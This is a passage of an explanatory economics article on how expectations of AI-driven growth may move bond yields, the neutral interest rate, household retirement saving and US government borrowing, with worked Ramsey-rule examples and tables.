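The same fall could also mean that investors saw a 0.098-point lower yearly chance of human extinction or of abundance so great that money no longer matters. Both outcomes make saving pointless, so in the model their probability affects interest rates the same way impatience does. But a lower chance of these outcomes cannot be the whole explanation, because it would raise the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds by the same percentage, and at long maturities the prices of ordinary bonds rose more.

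An effect of 0.049 points per release adds up to 1.5 points over 30 releases, which is most of the 2 percent a year by which US consumption has usually grown. It also implies that the releases together lowered interest rates by nearly three points. Yet the thirty-year real yield rose by about one point between November 2022 and December 2025, so something else would have had to raise it by almost four. It seems more likely that the estimates are too high, or that yields recovered between releases.

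### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in these studies are closed, meaning customers can use them but not download them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Its sample has 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases between late 2022 and 2025.

| Change by 15 trading days after release | Closed | Open-weight |
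|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thirty-year yield | −13 to −18 basis points | +11 to +15 basis points |
| Real thirty-year yield | −7 to −10 basis points | +7 to +9 basis points |

Across all 47 releases, the effect is close to zero. The difference between the two groups is more reliable than the rise around open-weight releases, which in some tests is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

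Open-weight models tend to be less capable than closed ones, and many come from Chinese companies, but neither fact explains the difference. Björkegren also finds no consistent difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. This conflicts with the pattern Andrews and Farboodi found among closed models.

If yields responded to AI progress in general, they should move in the same direction after open-weight and closed model releases. Björkegren suggests that open-weight models might encourage many more companies to borrow and invest, or that investors might expect the gains from open and closed models to go to different people. He does not test either idea, and the difference might also come from other events at the same times.

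His results affect how to interpret the 28-basis-point fall in r*, because Christensen and Rudebusch count only releases by four companies whose main models are closed. The fall might disappear if open-weight models were included, but a total change near zero would still explain none of the rise.

### Why might good news about AI lower yields?

Suppose yields do fall after closed releases. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should rise if investors think AI will raise growth. Investors might instead expect AI to slow growth, for example by replacing workers without producing much more, but then it's strange that they have paid so much for shares in AI companies. Economists have proposed several other explanations.

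**Uncertainty.** In the version of the Ramsey rule given earlier that allows for precautionary saving, with η at 2, one release could lower the interest rate by 0.1 percentage points if it raised the standard deviation of yearly growth from 2 to 3 points. For thirty releases to each lower the rate by that much, the standard deviation would have to reach about 12 points, which seems far too high. Andrews and Farboodi compare yields at different maturities and also find that uncertainty explains very little of the fall. But their model has only one typical household, so it leaves out people's uncertainty about whether they themselves will gain.

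**Gains that go to other people.** In Maresca's 2026 model, described earlier, bondholders may expect to consume less even as the economy grows. For example, owners of risky assets might consume 20 and workers 80 today, while ten years later owners consume 80 and workers 70. Total consumption grows by about 4 percent a year. With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1.5, applying the Ramsey rule to total consumption gives an interest rate of about 7 percent. But if owners do not borrow against their future gains and only workers trade safe bonds, the rate is about −1 percent, because workers expect to consume less.

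This could reconcile falling yields with optimism about AI. It would also mean that interest rates reflect the expectations of bond buyers, who may not be the people AI will enrich. But, as noted earlier, owners who know they will be much richer have a reason to borrow, which would raise the rate.

**Saving by the rich.** According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, Ricardo Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026) starts from evidence that wealthy households consume a smaller share of their income or wealth. An AI boom makes these households richer, which raises total saving and lowers interest rates. Low rates then help keep share prices and AI investment high. The extra saving comes from people AI has already made wealthier, whereas the Ramsey argument concerns people who expect to become wealthier later.

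If this explained the falls in yields, share prices should rise when companies release new models. In Andrews and Farboodi's data, neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several AI companies, moved much more than usual around releases. Owners of unlisted AI companies might have gained, but share prices would not reflect this.

Faster growth would make US government debt safer, because it would raise tax revenue by much more than spending. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, uses Congressional Budget Office estimates to show how large this effect could be. If annual productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion on programmes such as Social Security and Medicare.

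By one estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of the government's $32 trillion debt by $1.3 trillion, even after allowing for higher real interest rates. With half a point of extra growth, debt in 2055 would be about 124 percent of GDP instead of 172 percent. Investors who expect more growth might therefore accept lower yields on government bonds.

It is less clear how far yields would fall. For 0.1 percentage points of extra growth, the article gives a fall of about 70 basis points in its main text and 101 in its notes. Either figure would make yields extremely sensitive to small changes in growth forecasts. The article also warns that Congress could give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

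Two of Andrews and Farboodi's findings count against this explanation. The price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the releases, and yields on the bonds of financially strong companies also fell after good news about AI. The second finding is not decisive, since AI could make some of those companies safer too.

Safer debt also cannot easily explain why r* fell. Kung and Paron attribute the fall in yields to lower expected inflation, a smaller term premium and the higher value investors place on how safe and easy to sell government bonds are. All three can lower yields without changing the short-term real rate investors expect in the long run.

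None of these explanations accounts for why yields fall after good news about AI but do not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. Around the 13 releases that moved the forecast for general AI later, Metaculus forecasters still raised the probability of human-level AI before 2040 by an average of half a percentage point, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. But most of that difference comes from releases in 2022 and 2023, because by late 2023 the probability was already above 95 percent and had little room to rise.

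Christensen and Rudebusch found no support in data on saving rates and professional forecasts of inflation for any of the explanations they considered, including precautionary saving and lower inflation. The cause of the falls remains unknown, so the falls are not good evidence that investors expect AI to reduce growth.

### The dispute at the Federal Reserve

Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI will raise or lower r*. The answer matters because setting the policy rate too low for the economy causes inflation, while setting it too high causes unemployment.

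Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise r*, according to Christensen and Rudebusch. He said in a 2026 speech that companies will need more capital to use AI, and that "household savings could fall due to expectations of stronger real wage growth". The second reason is the argument for saving less, applied to workers. Barr had already raised his estimate of r* modestly because of higher productivity.

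Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, have argued that AI will let the economy produce much more at lower cost. Warsh describes the technology as "structurally disinflationary". On this view, the Federal Reserve can keep real rates lower for some time without causing inflation, which Christensen and Rudebusch interpret as a lower r*. (Miran's more recent claim that hopes of rapid growth explain today's high real rates is closer to Barr's position.)

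AI could lower the neutral policy rate even if it raises r*, provided it reduces inflation by more. Suppose r* is 1.5 percent and inflation is 3 percent, so the neutral policy rate is 4.5 percent. If AI raises r* to 2 percent but cuts inflation to 2 percent, the neutral policy rate falls to 4 percent. Warsh's claim that AI allows lower interest rates and Barr's claim that it raises r* would then both be correct.

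They disagree more deeply about timing. If AI quickly raises what the economy can produce and people are slow to spend more, real rates may have to fall for a while to keep workers and machines busy. If companies and households start spending more before AI has raised production much, real rates have to rise. In the standard growth model, lasting faster growth eventually raises r* in either case, unless the gains go mainly to people who save most of them.

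So far, companies have been the first to spend, and the boom in data centres fits Barr's prediction about them. His prediction that households will save less still needs evidence from household spending. In September 2026, surveys of US businesses found strong activity and rapidly rising costs, Phillips reports, and traders thought the Federal Reserve was more likely than not to raise rates in October and December. Oil prices and the war with Iran also raised costs, so AI is not the only reason they rose.

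## Should a household or a government act on the argument?

In January 2026, Elon Musk said on the *Moonshots* podcast that people shouldn't worry about saving for retirement in ten or twenty years, because "It won't matter" (Fortune, 2026). He expects AI and robots to end scarcity, but he qualified his advice with "If any of the things that we've said are true". Another Fortune article (2026), which quotes this condition, explains the reasoning that if robots can build houses, grow food and provide health care at almost no cost, wages will no longer determine who gets what.

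But low prices alone do not make savings irrelevant. Someone with no wages, pension or savings can buy nothing even at a tenth of today's prices. Musk's conclusion also requires that people get these goods free or that everyone has an income.

Allison Schrager replied in a Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives. She is optimistic about AI but thinks people will still need savings. If AI turns out like railways or electricity, growth may stay near the 2 percent it averaged between 1850 and 1929, and share prices probably won't rise enough to make up for how little Americans save. If AI is more powerful and cures cancer, people will have more years of retirement to pay for and will want human carers, whose wages will probably rise.

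Longer lives could greatly increase how much people need to save. Suppose someone works for forty years, earns no interest on savings and wants to consume the same amount every year. They would need to save a third of their pay for a twenty-year retirement and 43 percent for a thirty-year one. If wages triple over twenty years, an hour of care will probably also cost about three times as much, while money saved at 5 percent will grow only 2.65-fold. A worker whose pay has tripled can afford the higher price more easily than someone who has already retired.

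### A rule of thumb for retirement saving

Some people who expect transformative AI take a position between Musk's and Schrager's. They estimate the chance that it will *not* arrive before they retire, and save that fraction of what they otherwise would. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent saves half as much. The rule treats savings as worthless if transformative AI arrives by then, for example because everyone will be extremely rich.

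Even if that is true, the rule cuts saving too much. Let q be the chance that transformative AI does not arrive, c the worker's yearly consumption before retirement and d their yearly consumption in a retirement without it. If savings earn no interest and the worker is not impatient, the last unit saved should satisfy

u′(c) = q × u′(d)

which gives d/c = q^(1/η). The table applies this to a forty-year career and a twenty-year retirement with no pension. It shows how much to save as a share of what the worker would save if transformative AI were impossible.

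| Chance that transformative AI arrives first | Rule of thumb | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 86% | 90% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 72% | 78% |
| 90% | 10% | 14% | 29% | 41% |

The rule leaves out marginal utility. A worker who halves their saving will be much poorer in retirement if AI-driven growth doesn't arrive, so each dollar they do save becomes more valuable to them.

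The rule also uses the wrong probability. It should use the chance that the saver won't become rich, not the chance that transformative AI won't arrive, because AI could arrive without enriching them. If there is a 50 percent chance that it arrives but only a 25 percent chance that it enriches this saver, the rule should start from 75 percent rather than 50.

People who use the rule usually make two exceptions, one for anyone whose job AI may soon automate and one for anyone whose employer matches pension contributions. The second is easy to justify because an employer who adds a dollar for every dollar saved doubles the money immediately, which makes up for a 50 percent chance that the savings will be worthless.

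Savers can change their plans as they learn more about AI, but those who start late have to save much more each year. At a 5 percent return, someone who saves nothing for the first ten years of a forty-year career must save about 80 percent more per year afterward to end up with as much as someone who saves a fixed amount every year from the start.

### Will the saver share in the gains?

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This is likely to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half of that income. A different measure, reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026), is also at a record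 low.

AI cannot have caused most of this decline, because most of it happened before 2010. In a chart of nonfarm businesses in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, the share was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. But the decline shows that an economy can grow for decades while workers receive a shrinking share of its income.

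Average pay can rise even if workers' share of income falls. If output per worker rose tenfold, average pay would fall only if that share dropped below about 5 percent. Individual workers can still lose a great deal. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, cite research on telephone operators who lost their jobs to mechanical switches. Ten years later, they tended to have moved to lower-paying occupations or stopped working.

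A hypothetical nurse and translator each have $100,000 in savings and will earn $50,000 a year for the next ten years. Without AI, both would expect to keep earning that amount for another ten years. If we ignore interest, impatience and retirement, each should then spend $55,000 a year for all twenty years.

Now suppose AI will triple the nurse's pay after ten years and halve the translator's.

| | Pay in the second decade | Best yearly spending if borrowing is possible | Yearly spending now without borrowing |
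|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $50,000 | $55,000 | $55,000 |
| Nurse | $150,000 | $105,000 | $60,000 |
| Translator | $25,000 | $42,500 | $42,500 |

The nurse should save nothing and use up her existing savings over the first decade. She would like to spend far more, but a bank is unlikely to lend against a pay rise that AI might bring. The translator should save $7,500 a year and keep the $100,000 for later. With no interest or impatience, these answers hold for every η.

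Most workers do not know which of these futures they face. Suppose an accountant in the same position thinks her pay is equally likely to triple or halve in the second decade. Her expected pay for that decade is $87,500, 75 percent more than she earns now. Yet she should spend only about $53,000 a year if η = 1 and $49,000 if η = 2, less than the $55,000 she should spend if AI did not exist. Higher expected pay is a reason to spend more, but the risk of being poor outweighs it. She should spend more than $55,000 only if the chance of tripled pay is above 56 percent with η = 1, or 73 percent with η = 2.

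### What households are doing

Americans saved 4.1 percent of their after-tax income in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). If they had saved nothing, they could have spent only about 4 percent more. (The figure is an average, and many workers save much more than that while many retired people spend their savings.)

The saving rate was about 5 percent in the autumn of 2025 and fell to 3.8 percent in September 2026, according to Marketplace's *The economy grew 3.4% this summer* (2026). Jonathan Pingle, chief US economist at the bank UBS, told Marketplace that wealth from AI-related gains in share prices was supporting some people's spending. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) also lists spending out of wealth among the ways AI is pushing interest rates up.

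These shareholders may simply see that their shares are worth more, without expecting rapid growth. Saving can also fall because of hardship. Prices rose by 3.8 percent in the year to October, partly because of energy costs, and some households may have saved less to keep buying the same things.

Surveys suggest that many people see AI as a threat to their income. In a Pew survey, 71 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to Money Talks News' *People Fear AI Will Cause Job Loss, Not Growth, New Survey Finds* (2026). In a survey by the pension provider TIAA, 40 percent of respondents and 51 percent of Generation Z respondents considered AI at work a threat to their retirement plans, according to Cameron's *Why Gen Z’s wealth-building future could be threatened by AI*.

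In theory, people with such fears should save more, but the Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* found them more likely to expect to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year. It looked at workers in a national survey of about 1,300 household heads, carried out in December 2024 and again in December 2025. The share of workers who expected to save a smaller part rose from 11 to 21 percent. Those who feared losing their own job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect this than other workers, after allowing for income, recent saving and other characteristics.

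These workers may already have been short of money, or may have expected to lose their jobs so soon that they would have little left to save. Prices mattered too. In 2025, 35 percent of workers who could afford less than a year earlier expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11 percent of those who could afford as much as before.

Optimism did not have the predicted effect either. Workers who expected AI to raise productivity were less likely than others to expect a lower saving rate, although the argument from wealth suggests that people who expect higher pay should save less. These workers may have expected higher pay within the year, which would make saving easier.

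The survey recorded people's plans but not whether they followed them. It also distinguished saving from investing, so a worried worker who planned to buy shares instead of adding to a bank account might have reported a lower saving rate. Even so, it provides no evidence that households are saving less because they expect AI to make them rich.

### Does faster growth make public debt easier to carry?

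Unlike the nurse, a government can borrow now and leave repayment to richer future taxpayers. It can also invest less in things like roads and use the money for consumption.

Faster growth can make such borrowing safer by reducing debt relative to GDP, but it may also raise the interest rate. To keep debt constant as a share of GDP, a government needs a surplus before interest of about (r − g) × debt/GDP. If the government pays the Ramsey rate and consumption grows as fast as GDP, r − g is ρ + (η − 1)g, as in the earlier formula for share prices. The table gives the required surplus when ρ is 1 percent and debt equals a year's GDP, roughly its present level in the United States.

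| η | Growth of 2% | Growth of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6% of GDP | a deficit of 1% is affordable |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 3% | 11% |

If η is above one, the Ramsey rule predicts that interest rates rise by more than growth does, so faster growth makes government debt harder to sustain. The effect is gradual because bonds the government has already sold keep their old rates until they mature. Rates may also respond less than the rule predicts. In the international data of Chow and colleagues, real rates rose by only about half a point for each extra point of expected growth. If that continued to hold, faster growth would make debt easier to sustain.

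The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, assumes that interest rates rise by about as much as productivity growth. This is close to what the Ramsey rule gives with η = 1. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner use the office's forecasts to estimate what AI could do to US debt, which is on course to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent thirty years later. They model four scenarios without attaching probabilities to them:

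| Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Workers who lose their place in the workforce | Reduction in debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | None | 39% of GDP |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth | None | 49% |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 2% | 49% |
| 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 6% | 49% |

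Debt falls further when the gains go to the richest fifth, because they pay a higher average tax rate. In the last scenario, growth rises by twice as much but debt falls by no more, because Dynan and colleagues assume the government collects only about 15 percent of the extra capital income. If the richest fifth received the gains as a mix of wages and capital income, debt would fall by 94 percent of GDP.

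These scenarios are modest compared with the forecasts of Amodei or Aschenbrenner. Even in the last one, GDP after thirty years is only 35 percent higher than it would otherwise be. If everyone shared in that gain and η were 1.5, an extra dollar would do about 36 percent less good than without AI. But in that scenario, workers who keep their jobs gain only some improvement in public services, and those who lose their jobs are probably worse off, so AI gives most people no reason to save less.

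Public finances may also improve less than projected. Of the 39 points in the first scenario, 30 come from government spending that grows more slowly than GDP. For example, after people retire, their Social Security pensions rise with prices but not with wages. Congress has usually kept revenue and many kinds of spending roughly stable relative to GDP, so it might use the gains to raise spending or cut taxes.

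The estimate also depends on interest rates. If rates did not rise in the first scenario, debt would be another 12 percent of GDP lower. By the same arithmetic, an η of 1.5 would raise rates by another quarter of a percentage point and reduce the improvement from 39 to about 33 percent of GDP.

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) finds that an exceptionally large rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP within ten years. But longer retirements, lost jobs, higher interest rates, lower taxes on capital income and an AI arms race could together cancel more than half of that improvement.

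### How much should a government borrow?

Dynan and colleagues note that a Ramsey planner who expects faster growth might save less or more, depending on η. They conclude that this kind of analysis does not readily show whether the government should run larger deficits.

How much a government should borrow depends partly on how households and companies change their own saving. Suppose national saving should fall by 3 percent of GDP, but households respond to rising share prices by cutting theirs by 4 percent of GDP. The government should then borrow less. The right amount of borrowing also depends on whether the country was saving too much or too little before AI.

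The government still has a case for borrowing if it expects more growth than investors do. In August 2026 it could borrow for thirty years at a real rate of about 3 percent, while someone sure that consumption will rise tenfold over twenty years should require about 20 percent to lend.

The true cost depends on where the money comes from. If foreigners lend it, the country must repay them with interest. If the loan displaces investment at home, the country loses what that investment would have produced, which may be much more. The table shows the cost of raising consumption by $1,000 now and repaying the loan, or forgoing what the investment would have produced, twenty years later. The last three columns convert the later loss into an equally painful loss of consumption today, with ρ at zero and η at 1.5.

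| Source of the money | Consumption lost later | Cost if growth is 2% | Cost if consumption rises tenfold | Average cost at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign loan at 3% | $1,810 | $1,000 | $57 | $530 |
| Domestic investment that earns 8% | $4,660 | $2,570 | $147 | $1,360 |

If ordinary growth and AI-driven growth are equally likely, the foreign loan is a good bet, because the country roughly breaks even with ordinary growth and gains a great deal if AI makes people rich. Displacing investment that earns 8 percent is a bad bet, because the break-even return is about 6.4 percent.

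The same test applies to public investment. At even odds, the government could cancel a road that would earn 4 percent, but should still build a power line that would earn 10 percent. It should be especially careful about cutting research or electricity supply if the expected growth depends on them.

Borrowing could cost less than the table shows if AI left many people without work. In their last scenario, Dynan and colleagues note that the extra income goes to people who tend to save a lot, so demand might persistently fall short of what the economy can produce. The government could then borrow and spend without displacing much investment, because it would be using idle workers and machines.

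The calculation also assumes that everyone shares in the tenfold rise. If only owners of capital become rich, the government has to tax them to repay the debt. If it taxes workers who have gained nothing, repayment will hurt them much more than the table suggests.

### Helping poor people or raising everyone's consumption

Who gets the borrowed money also matters. With η at 1.5, $1,000 does about as much good for someone who consumes half the average as $2,830 does for someone with average consumption. The $2,830 exceeds every cost in the table, so if average taxpayers bear the later cost, the government should make this transfer even if growth stays at 2 percent and the loan displaces investment that earns 8 percent.

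A general tax cut has no such margin of safety, because much of the money goes to people who are already well off. A universal payment would be fairer, but Dynan and colleagues estimate that $15,000 a year for each person would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. They also cite research finding that universal payments would direct more of the money to middle-income households than existing programmes do.

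The case for helping poor people does not depend on AI, and the government could pay for that help by taxing rich people today instead of borrowing. Expected growth makes borrowing more attractive relative to those taxes. It also strengthens the case for raising the incomes of poor pensioners now, since many of them will die before the growth arrives.

A government could also help more people share in AI's gains. Dynan and colleagues suggest that it might buy a modest amount of stock through a public fund now, or commit to doing so if capital's share of income rises above a set level. The fund could lose money, especially if the government borrowed to buy the stock. But if the fund paid out to everyone, its payments would be largest when profits were high, including if they rose because AI replaced workers. With that protection, the accountant could safely save less of her own pay.
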